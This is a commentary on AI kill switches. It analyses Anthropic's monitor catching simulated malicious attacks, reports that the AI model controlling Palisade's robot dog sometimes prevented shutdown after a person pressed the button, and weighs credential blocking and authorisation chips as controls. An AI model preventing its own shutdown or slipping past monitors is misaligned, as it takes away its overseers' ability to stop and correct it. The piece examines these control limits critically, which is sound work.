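Anthropic's figures show why the word "switch" suggests more control than people have. Axios reports that the company's monitoring caught 50% of malicious behaviour. In a test of 40 simulated attacks, each run ten times, the monitor caught 8 every time, missed 20 every time, and so must have caught the other 12 between one and nine times each. Its average chance of catching an attack in a single trial was therefore between 23% and 47%. The 50% appears to count attacks that the monitor caught at least once in ten trials, but it may get only one chance to catch a real attack. A stop button doesn't help if nobody knows there is something to stop, which was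 Wiener's point about ataxia.

The AI model controlling Palisade's robot dog sometimes prevented a shutdown after a person had pressed the button. A news story about a robot that refuses to die makes this sound like Radius, a leader of the robot revolt in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, but the model was more likely trying to finish its patrol.

Most of the switches that Axios describes suit software better than robots. A product from MuleSoft, which Salesforce owns, blocks the credentials that an agent uses to reach other systems. Blocking a hospital robot's access to the pharmacy would stop it from collecting more drugs, but the robot would keep moving. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that would run only with valid authorisation. These would work like a permission timer and could be used in a robot's own computer, but a humanoid's chip would have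 to keep running until the robot had sat down.
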